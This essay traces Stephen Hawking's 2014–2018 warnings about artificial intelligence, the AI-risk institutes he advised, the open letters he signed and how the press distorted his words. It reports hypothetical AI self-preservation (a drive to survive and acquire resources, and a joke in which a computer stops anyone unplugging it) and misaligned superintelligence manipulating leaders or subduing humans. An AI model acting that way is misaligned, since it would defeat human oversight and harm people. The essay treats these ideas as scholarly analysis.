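# Stephen Hawking's public warnings about artificial intelligence and how the media carried them, 2014–2018

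## Who Hawking was and where concern about AI stood in early 2014

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge, famous for his work on black holes and for *A Brief History of Time*, his popular book on cosmology. From April 2014 until his death in March 2018, he warned in articles, interviews and speeches that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might end human civilisation or transform it. He did not work in AI. Mathematicians, philosophers and programmers had discussed the same concern since the 1960s, mostly out of public view, and few of the people who shared it in 2014 were nearly as well known as Hawking.

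### A physicist with a famous voice

Hawking came to Cambridge as a doctoral student in 1962. Shortly after his 21st birthday, doctors told him that he had an incurable disease, which turned out to be a form of motor neurone disease, and that he probably had two years to live. He lived for another 55 years, during which he proved theorems about the origin of the universe, worked out in 1974 that black holes should give off radiation, and held Isaac Newton's former professorship at Cambridge for thirty years.

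Hawking was eminent among physicists, and his popular books made him famous with the public. Carr, Ellis and colleagues (2020) report in *Stephen William Hawking*, the Royal Society's memoir of him, that *A Brief History of Time* sold more than 10 million copies in some 35 languages in the 20 years after 1988. It spent a record 237 weeks on the Sunday Times bestseller list, according to the University of Cambridge's obituary, *Professor Stephen Hawking 1942 - 2018*. He appeared in *The Simpsons*, *Star Trek* and *The Big Bang Theory*. In 2012 he starred in the opening ceremony of the London Paralympics, which Carr and colleagues think gave him perhaps the largest audience of his life. Christopherson (2013), in *How Stephen Hawking communicates*, called him one of the most recognisable people on the planet, partly because of his synthesised speech.

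He needed the synthesiser because surgeons had to open his windpipe in 1985 to save him from pneumonia, and the operation ended what little natural speech he had left. Bell's *Stephen Hawking's Eternal Voice* traces the sound to Dennis Klatt, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who made it from recordings of himself. Versions of Klatt's voice were a common default in talking computers and telephone information lines for a couple of decades, but listeners came to hear it as Hawking's alone, partly because he refused to change it for the rest of his life. Bell notes that when he died, many press notices gave more attention to his voice than to Hawking radiation.

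Speaking through a machine also affected his prose. His first synthesiser allowed about 15 words a minute. Carr and colleagues attribute his direct style to his disability, since every sentence took effort and he therefore kept sentences short. They add that his pronouncements carried great authority and were often enigmatic because they were so brief. This suited newspapers, which could fit a short, flat sentence from a famous man whole into a headline. Reporters also could not expect him to qualify it at length on the spot.

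When Research!America, an American group that campaigns for research funding, asked people to name a living scientist, only 19 per cent could do so, according to Raw Story's *81 percent of Americans can't name a single living scientist* (2018). Hawking was the most common answer, given by 27 per cent of those people, ahead of the astrophysicist and television presenter Neil deGrasse Tyson with 19 per cent. That means roughly one American in twenty named Hawking. The figure surely understates how many people knew who he was, because recalling a name unprompted is much harder than recognising a face. In Research!America's *Can You Name A Living Scientist?* (2026), nearly eight years after his death, Hawking still made up 2 per cent of the names respondents gave.

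Hawking was a clear example of a celebrity scientist, someone whose name and image are familiar to people who do not follow science. Eight colleagues who wrote his Royal Society memoir saw a drawback to this fame. They wrote that his comments drew "exaggerated attention" even on subjects where he had no special expertise, such as philosophy, the danger from aliens and intelligent machines.

### The worry before Hawking

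In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965), a wartime codebreaker and friend of Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom credits Good with the first clear statement of this idea. Such a machine is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual task.

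Good was hopeful about the machine. He thought human survival depended on building it early, and he guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He said it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom left out this condition when he quoted Good's sentence in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), but he included it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that the reading site Bookmate reproduces. Between 2005 and 2014, the people who took Good seriously had become much more worried about the condition.

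The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized the name "singularity" for this turning point. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Besides a thinking computer, he wrote, large networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain.

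In the 1990s superhuman AI was mainly a subject for transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Max More and Tom Morrow had started a magazine called *Extropy* in 1988, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute, whose mailing list introduced many people to these ideas. Transhumanists were also interested in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), molecular machines and copying minds into computers. Outsiders found this mix of interests odd, and the writer Ed Regis had already published a humorous book about some of these circles in 1990, *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*. When Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, they wanted an academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in some earlier gatherings. Bostrom is describing his own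 association here, so he is not a neutral historian, but he is a good source on how its members thought outsiders saw them.

Small institutes grew out of these circles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI, posted a document called "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians mailing list and two others on 1 January 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By the end of July he had an organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which originally aimed to bring about advanced AI sooner. Yudkowsky then came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute turned to studying the danger. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with a staff of philosophers,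 computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. It was initially set up for three years but lasted until 2024.

The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew out of a conversation in a taxi. In 2011, the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn told him that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price (2013) recalls in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he had not seen a strong case for quite that much pessimism, but he was impressed and introduced Tallinn to the cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. In 2012 the university announced the three men's plan for the centre. None of them did research on AI, and Price disclaimed any great expertise in it.

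Price used "existential risks" to mean, roughly, catastrophic risks to the species that arise from human technology. CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, gave a wider definition in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* that also covers asteroids. The term is usually used in this wider sense, to mean a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. It could therefore include a future in which people live on indefinitely under machines they cannot correct.

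Price's essay also contains an early popular illustration of what researchers now call alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. In early 2014 writers on the subject more often spoke of "friendly AI" or "the control problem". In the essay's example, a machine with the simple goal of producing IKEA furniture might work out that it could produce vastly more by taking control of resources that people need to survive. The machine has no hostility to anyone, but its goal takes no account of people.

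Tallinn also co-founded the newest of the institutes, the Future of Life Institute, in March 2014, with the cosmologists Max Tegmark of MIT and Anthony Aguirre, and with Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark.

### What an establishment name was worth

People who held these views knew they had an image problem. In the university's announcement, Price, one of the Cambridge founders, called it an additional danger if such risks stayed outside "serious" investigation for sociological reasons, and he offered Cambridge as a place to give them "academic respectability". MIRI's name change is less clear evidence of this concern. MIRI (2013) explained that it dropped the word Singularity to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had acquired its annual conference, but MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) also mentions researchers who said they could feel awkward working under a name that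 sounded too narrow. Strangers who met the argument alongside cryonics and mailing-list manifestos could easily dismiss it without listening. Hawking's name made that harder, because he had been a fellow of the Royal Society since the age of 32, had held Newton's chair, and had received the Medal of Freedom from President Obama. His involvement was not evidence that the worry was correct, but it gave people a reason to hear the argument.

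Hawking sat on the advisory boards of two of the institutes. He was on CSER's board by 6 May 2014, when the University of Cambridge (2014) announced that he and two fellow board members had joined the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek in calling for more research on the possible risks of AI. The other two were Tegmark and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. CSER also presented all three as its advisors when it publicised their joint article. Hawking was a founding member of the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board, and the institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam* describes him as a long-time collaborator who sometimes answered emails faster than graduate students did.

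Many of these connections were between physicists. Rees and Hawking had both been research students of Dennis Sciama and had worked for a time in the same building. (Rees also co-edited the memoir in which Hawking's colleagues describe the attention to his views on intelligent machines as exaggerated.) Tegmark and Aguirre are cosmologists, and Wilczek is a physicist. Hawking did not work in AI research, but he was something of an insider among the people organising concern about it. He advised two of the organisations making the case, so his agreement does not carry the weight of an independent judgement, though readers who know him only as the world's most famous physicist may take it for one.

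### What else happened in 2014

Other events in 2014 could account for much of the attention that AI risk received after Hawking's warnings that year. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July and in the United States in September. It set out how a superintelligent machine might come about and why people would find it hard to control, and it reached the New York Times list of bestselling science books. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was also a celebrity from outside AI research. In August he publicized the book by recommending it on Twitter, and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October, at MIT, he compared developing AI to summoning a demon.

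AI had also become news. In deep learning, researchers train neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple connected units and learn by adjusting the strength of each connection. In 2012 a University of Toronto team used such a network to win ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose researchers had trained neural networks to play Atari video games. Editors would have wanted more stories about AI in 2014 even if Hawking had never mentioned it.

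Hawking was in the news more than usual. *The Theory of Everything*, a film about his life with his first wife, Jane, came out in 2014 and won Eddie Redmayne an Academy Award the following year. Some of the interest in what Hawking said that winter must have come from the film.

The dates help a little in separating these causes. Hawking's joint article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek appeared in the spring, before Bostrom's book and Musk's remarks, so neither can explain the attention it got. His best-known warning, in a BBC interview in December, came after both, when journalists were already following the story. Anyone who simply compares the periods before and after that interview, or after anything he said later, will attribute to Hawking some of the influence of Bostrom, Musk and the engineers.

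Hawking could clearly provide amplification, the extra reach a message gains when repetition, headlines and pictures carry it beyond its first publication. The ideas were decades old, and other people had worked them out in far more detail than he did. What did fame from outside AI research add to the concern about AI, and what did it distort?

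## What Hawking said about AI, from 2014 to his posthumous book

Hawking was already warning about intelligent machines in September 2001, when he told the German magazine *Focus* of "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over". He argued that computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months, whereas anyone who altered human DNA would have to wait about 18 years to see the effect. Several newspapers took him to mean that people should re-engineer their genes to keep ahead, and The Independent headed its story *Hawking: it's time for GM people* (Carrell, 2001). Angelica (2001) asked Hawking for his original English for *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. In it, the step he called urgent was to connect computers directly to the brain, so that they would add to human intelligence.

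Hawking had voiced this fear more than twelve years before he returned to it in 2014. This time he wrote with co-authors, one of them a leading AI researcher, and made a much fuller argument.

### The joint article of April 2014

Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek used *Transcendence*, a science-fiction thriller with Johnny Depp that opened in April 2014, as the hook for *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an article in the Huffington Post. They wrote that the film was opening "this weekend", and a blogger had reposted the article by Tuesday 22 April, so it must have come out within a day or two of 19 April. The Independent ran it again on 1 May, with slight differences, as *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). In the American text, which Wei quoted in *We should take Skynet seriously*,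 the four writers call on everyone to act, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", a phrase missing from the Independent's version.

Hawking and his co-authors begin with existing technology such as self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and voice assistants like Siri. They expect these achievements to look minor compared with what the coming decades will bring. They argue that everything civilisation offers comes from human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies it. Most people, they suggest, would hope for an end to war, disease and poverty. Success in creating AI, they write, "would be the biggest event in human history", but it might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

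They warn that in the near term armies may build weapons that choose and attack their own targets. In the medium term, AI may bring "great wealth and great dislocation", a point from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age*. In the long term, they see no law of physics that prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. Machines with superhuman intelligence could then keep improving their own design, as Good had recognized in 1965. They imagine such technology outsmarting financial markets, manipulating leaders and developing weapons that people cannot understand. They write that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on whether it can be controlled at all.

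Hawking and his co-authors say much less about a remedy. They ask whether people would just promise to leave the lights on if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades. They complain that few people do serious research on the problem outside a handful of non-profit institutes, four of which they name, and ask readers to consider what they could do. They mention that others want a treaty against autonomous weapons but propose no law or pause of their own. Hawking and Tegmark both had ties to the named institutes, so the article was partly an appeal for their own cause.

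Near the end, they wrote that humanity was facing "potentially the best or worst thing" ever to happen to it.

### Two interviews in 2014

On 15 June 2014 the comedian John Oliver broadcast an interview with Hawking on his HBO show, and Salon (2014) posted it the next day. In Last Week Tonight's *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview*, Oliver reads out the "biggest event" sentence, introducing it with "you said" although four people had signed it. He then asks whether robots are going to destroy humanity. Hawking answers that AI could be "a real danger in the not-too-distant future". Business Insider's *Physicist Stephen Hawking Demonstrates Perfect Comic Timing With John Oliver* quotes him as adding that it could "design improvements to itself and outsmart us all".

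Oliver suggests that he could simply unplug the robot. Hawking replies with a joke in which scientists build an intelligent computer and ask it whether there is a God. The computer answers, "There is now," and lightning strikes the plug so that nobody can turn it off. Hawking does not mention benefits or research in the exchange, which was on a comedy programme, and Oliver does not ask about them.

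Hawking gave his most famous warning about AI on 2 December 2014, when a reporter asked about his new speech system. Intel had built the system, which used a basic form of AI, with software from SwiftKey, a British company whose phone keyboard learned a user's habits and suggested the next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he replied, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He said he had found the primitive forms of AI developed so far very useful, but he feared one that could match or surpass humans. Such a machine, he said, would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster. He added, "Humans, who are limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete ..."

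An AI specialist who disagreed with Hawking gave a different account of the question in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, writing that someone had asked Hawking how far engineers had come towards creating AI. The article also quotes a slightly different opening to his answer. The BBC did the interview, so its account is probably better, though it also paraphrases the question. In both accounts, Hawking was giving a short answer to a reporter's question.

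The Financial Times also covered that day's event, in *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, which quotes him reusing his own lines. They include the sentence about slow biological evolution, word for word, "outsmart us all" and the "not-too-distant future" from the Oliver interview, and the comparison of 18 years with 18 months from 2001. Composing each sentence was laborious for him, so he had good reason to keep the ones that worked.

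The newspaper also reported that he wanted space colonies to avoid a "near-certainty" of technological catastrophe. Hawking had said that some disaster to the Earth was a near certainty over the next 1,000 or 10,000 years, and he listed the threats as nuclear war, global warming, engineered viruses and any further dangers from new technologies. This was not an estimate of the danger from AI, for which he gave no probability in any of his articles, speeches or Reddit answers.

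### The research letter and the London talk

Hawking signed two open letters about AI in 2015, each with a different request. People often confuse them because the Future of Life Institute was behind both and Elon Musk also signed both.

The earlier letter came out on 11 January 2015. (The Future of Life Institute's website now dates it 28 October, but *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) and CSER both announced it in January.) In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), the signatories welcome the progress of AI and recommend research on making it "robust and beneficial". Their closest statement to a warning is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mention "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, superintelligence, a ban or a slowdown. A longer document attached to the letter lists research topics,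 including loss of control.

Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed the letter on the first day, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Signatories later included the leading deep learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and all three founders of DeepMind. Researchers could sign the letter without sharing Hawking's fears, and Hawking's own signature adds little to what he had said himself.

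Four months later he spoke at Google's Zeitgeist conference outside London. CSER posted the video, *Theoretical Physicist – The Theory of Everything* (2015), on 12 May. The next day Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking AI speech*, recommended it as a brief history of intelligence. The talk opens with lines from Hawking's lecture *Life in the Universe* (1996), including the joke that much human behaviour has been "pretty stupid". Long stretches of the rest come from the 2014 article.

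He also argued that an earthworm's brain does not differ in kind from a computer, and that evolution means a human brain does not differ in kind from an earthworm's. Computers could therefore, in principle, match or exceed human intelligence. In *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021), a transcript of the talk, he says that computers "are likely to overtake humans in intelligence" within a century, and that people will then need to make sure the computers' goals are "aligned with ours". CIO's *Stephen Hawking warns computers will overtake humans within 100 years* (2015) reports him as saying that computers "will" overtake humans. The transcript comes from an unsigned blog and so deserves some caution, but his posthumous book also uses "are likely to". CIO also described the January letter as a warning that AI development "should not go on uncontrolled", which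 is much sterner than the letter itself.

Two passages in the talk differ from the 2014 article. In the article, Hawking warned that AI might develop weapons beyond human understanding, and in the talk he warned of it "potentially subduing us" with them. He had become more optimistic about jobs, saying that automation might bring "both great prosperity and equality", where the article had "great dislocation".

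Hawking said people should plan ahead with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI and aim to get things right the first time, because there may be only one chance. People made repeated mistakes with fire, he said, before they invented the fire extinguisher.

### The weapons letter

In the same talk Hawking asked whether anyone wanted cheap AI weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", on sale to criminals and terrorists. The same phrase appears in the second open letter, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), which its organisers announced on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. (Here too the website gives a later date, 9 February 2016.) Hawking used the phrase in public eleven weeks before the letter appeared, but he may not have coined it, since he sat on the institute's advisory board and may have seen a draft.

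The signatories define autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention. The definition includes armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit a description, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because humans choose their targets. The signatories say such weapons are feasible within years and, unlike nuclear bombs, need no costly or rare materials. They expect that once one major power builds them, others will follow, and that the weapons will eventually reach terrorists and dictators who want tighter control of their people. They ask for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

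More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter by the day it was announced, and *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (CSER, 2015) listed Hawking among the CSER advisers who had signed. The letter warns about harm done by people and does not mention superintelligence or human extinction. It is the only one of his statements on AI that asks governments to ban something specific.

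### The Reddit answers

Hawking explained his views on AI most carefully in a question session on Reddit. The moderators gathered questions on 27 July 2015, readers voted for their favourites, and Hawking chose which to answer. His replies were out by 8 October, the date on the archived copy, *Science AMA Series* (Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023). *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted his replies about AI.

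A teacher of AI complained that the press presented Hawking as a believer in "evil AI". The teacher thought the real danger was software that ruthlessly optimises a goal its programmers had specified badly. Hawking agreed, and said the media often misrepresent what people say. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He argued that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals weren't also theirs. He compared this to someone who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill without hating ants.

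A biologist objected that living things compete because natural selection has shaped them to, and that an AI would have no such history. Hawking granted this, saying that a designed machine could in principle have any goal. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that a very intelligent machine would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. He warned that people could then lose the resources they depend on. In the BBC interview, he had given only the conclusion of this argument.

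In another answer, he told a recent graduate that AI researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, and that nobody should trust anyone who claimed to know whether it would come in their lifetime. This was more cautious than his phrase elsewhere, "the not-too-distant future". Asked about unemployment, he dropped the optimism he had expressed in May. He wrote that if machines produce everything people need, everyone can live in luxurious leisure, or most people can end up "miserably poor" because the machines' owners lobby successfully against sharing the wealth. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome.

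### Power and jobs in 2016

On 19 October 2016 Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a new research institute in Cambridge, with a short speech. The transcript in University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* matches the centre's own, *LCFI Launch* (Hawking, 2016). He kept most of the structure he had used in 2014, but of the earlier examples he kept only self-driving cars and replaced the others with a computer that had won at the board game Go. He added to the benefits the hope that AI might help undo the damage industrialisation had done to nature. The dangers now included "new ways for the few to oppress the many" and "great disruption to our economy".

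He also said that AI "could develop a will of its own" and that this will might conflict with ours. A year earlier, on Reddit, he had explained why a machine doesn't need a will to be dangerous. The two statements are consistent if "will" only means a set of goals and the drives that follow from them. But listeners in the hall were more likely to picture the rebellious robots of films, an image he had blamed on the media.

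Hawking said the rise of powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity". He recalled that he and a few others had called in 2014 for more research, and said he was glad someone had listened.

Six weeks later he wrote about jobs in The Guardian. Boyle (2016), a science journalist, summarised the article on 1 December, and the World Economic Forum's *This will be the impact of automation and AI on jobs* (2016) quotes it at length. The article was mainly about the anger behind the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump. Hawking wrote that automation had already destroyed many factory jobs and that AI would probably extend the losses "deep into the middle classes", leaving only the most caring, creative or supervisory work. He also wrote that the internet allowed tiny groups of people to make enormous profits while employing hardly anyone. He called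 this inevitable and a form of progress, but also "socially destructive".

He described the present as "the most dangerous moment in the development of humanity". He was writing about inequality, climate change, overpopulation and disease together, and mentioned AI as a cause of unemployment, though out of context the quotation could be mistaken for another warning about superintelligence. He thought that members of the elite, himself included, had to learn from the two votes.

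### The last year, and the book

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree limits on their own research. The conference produced 23 non-binding principles for AI. GeekWire singled out a requirement that human authorities be able to audit how an AI system works. Hawking endorsed the list, as Grebey reports in *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I*. So did almost 2,300 other people, including 880 AI and robotics researchers, according to PACE Today. Hawking added no words of his own, so his endorsement shows little about how he ranked the principles.

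Hawking spoke by video at the opening of the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing on 27 April 2017. CGTN's *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017) confirms the date. The South China Morning Post (2017) led with the "best or the worst" line. The fullest quotations are in Computerworld's *Humanity could be 'infinitely helped' by AI — or destroyed by it*, published after a later screening in Sydney. In the talk, he combined the hopeful speech of 2016 with the grim answer of 2014. He repeated that AI could take off on its own, that humans would be superseded, and that he feared the consequences of a machine that could match or surpass people.

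The Beijing talk is also the most technical of his statements. On weapons, he asked how a ban should define autonomy and who should answer for misuse. He also raised the use of AI to interpret large sets of surveillance data. On loss of control, he said that existing tools were inadequate, naming reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and simple utility functions, which score outcomes by desirability. He said more research was needed to solve the control problem.

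On Monday 6 November 2017, Hawking addressed the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All*, quotes him as saying that success with AI could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation, "Or the worst. We just don't know." Inquirer's *AI development 'could be worst event in history of civilization'* (2017) also reports the old argument that computers can in theory match and exceed human intelligence. Ingham (*Stephen Hawking*), who was in the audience, thought Hawking's view was more complex than the headlines of doom.

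Only a week earlier, according to Detrick, Hawking had told Wired that he thought AI would eventually replace humans. This is Detrick's paraphrase, and reporters had changed Hawking's "likely to" to "will" before, so his actual remark may have been less certain. Still, any version of it is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had mellowed.

Hawking died in March 2018, and *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out that October. According to the publisher's note, reproduced in *Why We Must Ask the Big Questions* (2020), he kept an enormous archive of his responses to such questions, including speeches. The chapter on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, seems to have been drawn from that archive. Its core is the 2014 article as he had revised it for the London talk. The chapter adds the BBC answer, paragraphs of the Leverhulme speech, and the ant and snail comparisons from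 Reddit, where he had written that AI might one day exceed human intelligence by more than ours exceeds a snail's. It ends with the joke about God and the plug.

Some of the chapter is new, such as a passage on a European Parliament report about legal personhood for robots and the need for a kill switch. But most of its sentences date from 2014 to 2016, so they weren't written as Hawking's final word in 2018. He died before the book was published, and the text alone doesn't show how much of the arrangement was his.

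### The statements compared

The table shows what each of the main texts covers. A dash means the subject is absent or mentioned only in passing.

| Statement | Extinction or loss of control | Weapons | Jobs | Concentration of power | Benefits | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint article, Apr 2014 | AI might be the last event in human history | Autonomous weapons | Wealth and dislocation | – | End of war, disease and poverty | More research |
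| Oliver interview, Jun 2014 | AI could outsmart us all | – | – | – | – | – |
| BBC interview, Dec 2014 | End of the human race | – | – | – | Existing AI useful | – |
| Research letter, Jan 2015 | – | – | – | – | End of disease and poverty | Research on robust, beneficial AI |
| London talk, May 2015 | Might be the last event; AI might subdue us | Arms race | Prosperity and equality | – | End of war, disease and poverty | Aligned goals; stop the arms race |
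| Weapons letter, Jul 2015 | – | Main subject | – | Dictators' control of their people | General | Ban |
| Reddit answers, Oct 2015 | Humans in the position of ants | – | Leisure or poverty | Owners of machines | Shared wealth | Start research now |
| Leverhulme speech, Oct 2016 | Might be the last event; a will of its own | Autonomous weapons | Great disruption | The few oppress the many | End of disease and poverty; repair of nature | Research |
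| Guardian article, Dec 2016 | – | – | Middle-class losses | Profits for tiny groups | – | Cooperation |
| Beijing talk, Apr 2017 | Humans superseded or destroyed | Should there be a ban? | Millions of jobs lost | – | Repair of nature | Research on control |
| Book chapter, Oct 2018 | Humans superseded; a will of its own | Arms race | Prosperity and equality | – | End of disease and poverty; medicine | Aligned goals; research |

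### Whether he grew milder

From 2014 on, Hawking warned both that AI could end the human race and that it would be either the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. The more balanced wording came first, in a joint article in April 2014, more than seven months before he gave the grimmer warning in a BBC interview. He used the balanced wording again in his Leverhulme speech of 2016, but he repeated most of the grim passage in Beijing in 2017, and it is also in his book. Someone who knows only the BBC interview and the Leverhulme speech would therefore wrongly conclude that he had become less alarmed.

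If anything, Hawking's description of AI as the best or worst thing to happen to humanity became firmer. In April 2014 it was "potentially" the best or worst. In May 2015 superintelligent AI "would be" one or the other, on Reddit it was "likely to be", and in October 2016 the rise of powerful AI "will be". The last version leaves no room for a moderately good or bad outcome. Other phrases became weaker. Success in creating AI "would be" the biggest event in human history in 2014, but by 2016 it "could be" the biggest in the history of our civilisation, and losing a civilisation is a smaller loss than losing the species. In Lisbon "the last" became "the worst", and the book then returned to the 2014 wording. I doubt that such small changes, in both directions, mean that Hawking changed his mind.

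How starkly Hawking warned about AI depended more on the format than on the year. His starkest lines come from interviews with *Focus*, John Oliver, the BBC, the Financial Times and probably Wired. In his own writing and speeches, he nearly always discussed the benefits alongside the dangers. The Beijing talk combines the starker language with this balanced approach because he pasted an interview answer into the speech.

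The range of harms he warned about did change. The joint article of 2014 had one sentence on the economy and did not mention who would profit. From his Reddit answers of October 2015 onwards, he worried about the owners of the machines, and for about a year he warned of inequality and oppression as well as extinction. Little of this reached the book's chapter on AI, which omits the Reddit answer about shared wealth and the line about the few and the many. The chapter includes his sentence from May 2015 about "great prosperity and equality" but gives no indication that he had since come to expect the opposite.

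His proposed remedies also changed. In 2001 he wanted to connect computers to brains so that people could keep up. From 2014 he wanted research into keeping the machines under control, and in the book he describes a link between brain and computer only as "the future of communication". He first mentioned that other people wanted a weapons treaty, and later signed a call for a ban. He never asked for a halt to AI research in general.

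### Shared and borrowed sentences

Many of the lines that people quote as Hawking's first appeared in the joint article, which four people signed. They include the descriptions of AI as the biggest event in history and as the best or worst thing to happen to humanity, the comparison to leaving the lights on for arriving aliens, and the image of machines outsmarting financial markets. Nothing in the article shows who wrote which sentence. Hawking kept using these lines on his own for years, and people came to credit them to him alone. The quotations left out Russell, the only AI researcher of the four, although his name was the best reason to think that the article was technically sound.

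The book's chapter also repeats, almost word for word and in Hawking's voice, a passage on the last twenty years of AI research from the January 2015 letter, which thousands of people had signed. In Beijing he said it was very important for everybody to know that AI researchers were seriously thinking about these concerns. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who had signed the letter, had said nearly the same thing about it in January 2015. Hawking's questions in Beijing about how a dangerous superintelligence might arise came from the document attached to the letter, which echoed Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft.

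Hawking's oddest borrowing was from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who disagreed with him. The BBC had interviewed Carpenter to balance its story in December 2014. He was betting that AI would be a force for good, but said we cannot know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us infinitely, ignore and sideline us, or "conceivably" destroy us. Hawking used almost the same words when he spoke to the Beijing audience in 2017, and Computerworld attributed the phrase "infinitely helped" to him in its headline. Carpenter had also said that people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time". The book's chapter credits a version of this claim to unnamed "others", and Hawking replies that, although he is well known as an optimist about the human race, he is "not so sure".

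## The argument in the warnings and the replies of AI researchers

Hawking's most famous warnings give little more than a conclusion, and he never set out the whole case step by step. His own words do supply the steps, though:

1. There is "no deep difference" between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can achieve.
2. Computers can therefore, in theory, match human intelligence and exceed it.
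3. An AI that is better than people at designing AI could improve itself without their help, at an ever-increasing rate.
4. Humans, with only slow biological evolution to rely on, couldn't compete.
5. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and if those goals weren't aligned with ours, it would harm us without any malice.

Hawking concluded that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The claims about brains and computers come from his 2016 speech, which the University of Cambridge transcribed. He discussed rapid redesign and slow evolution with the BBC, and explained the point about goals in the Reddit answers that Tegmark reprinted. The book chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* contains all five claims, scattered among other material.

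Each step of the argument needs only to be possible, not likely, because the conclusion is only about what "could" happen. Hawking's other claim, that AI will bring people either the best or the worst outcome in their history, is harder to support because it requires a reason to rule out everything in between. He didn't give one, and he didn't explain why a machine's goals would differ from ours. His co-author Stuart Russell provided most of that explanation and also wrote the most thorough replies to the AI researchers who disagreed.

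### Brains, computers and what "smarter" means

The philosopher David Chalmers had already made a more careful case for human-level AI in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result would be an AI. Roger Penrose, who worked with Hawking on the origin of the universe, thinks a computer can't do this because the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes, which would be artificial even if it weren't a computer in the ordinary sense.

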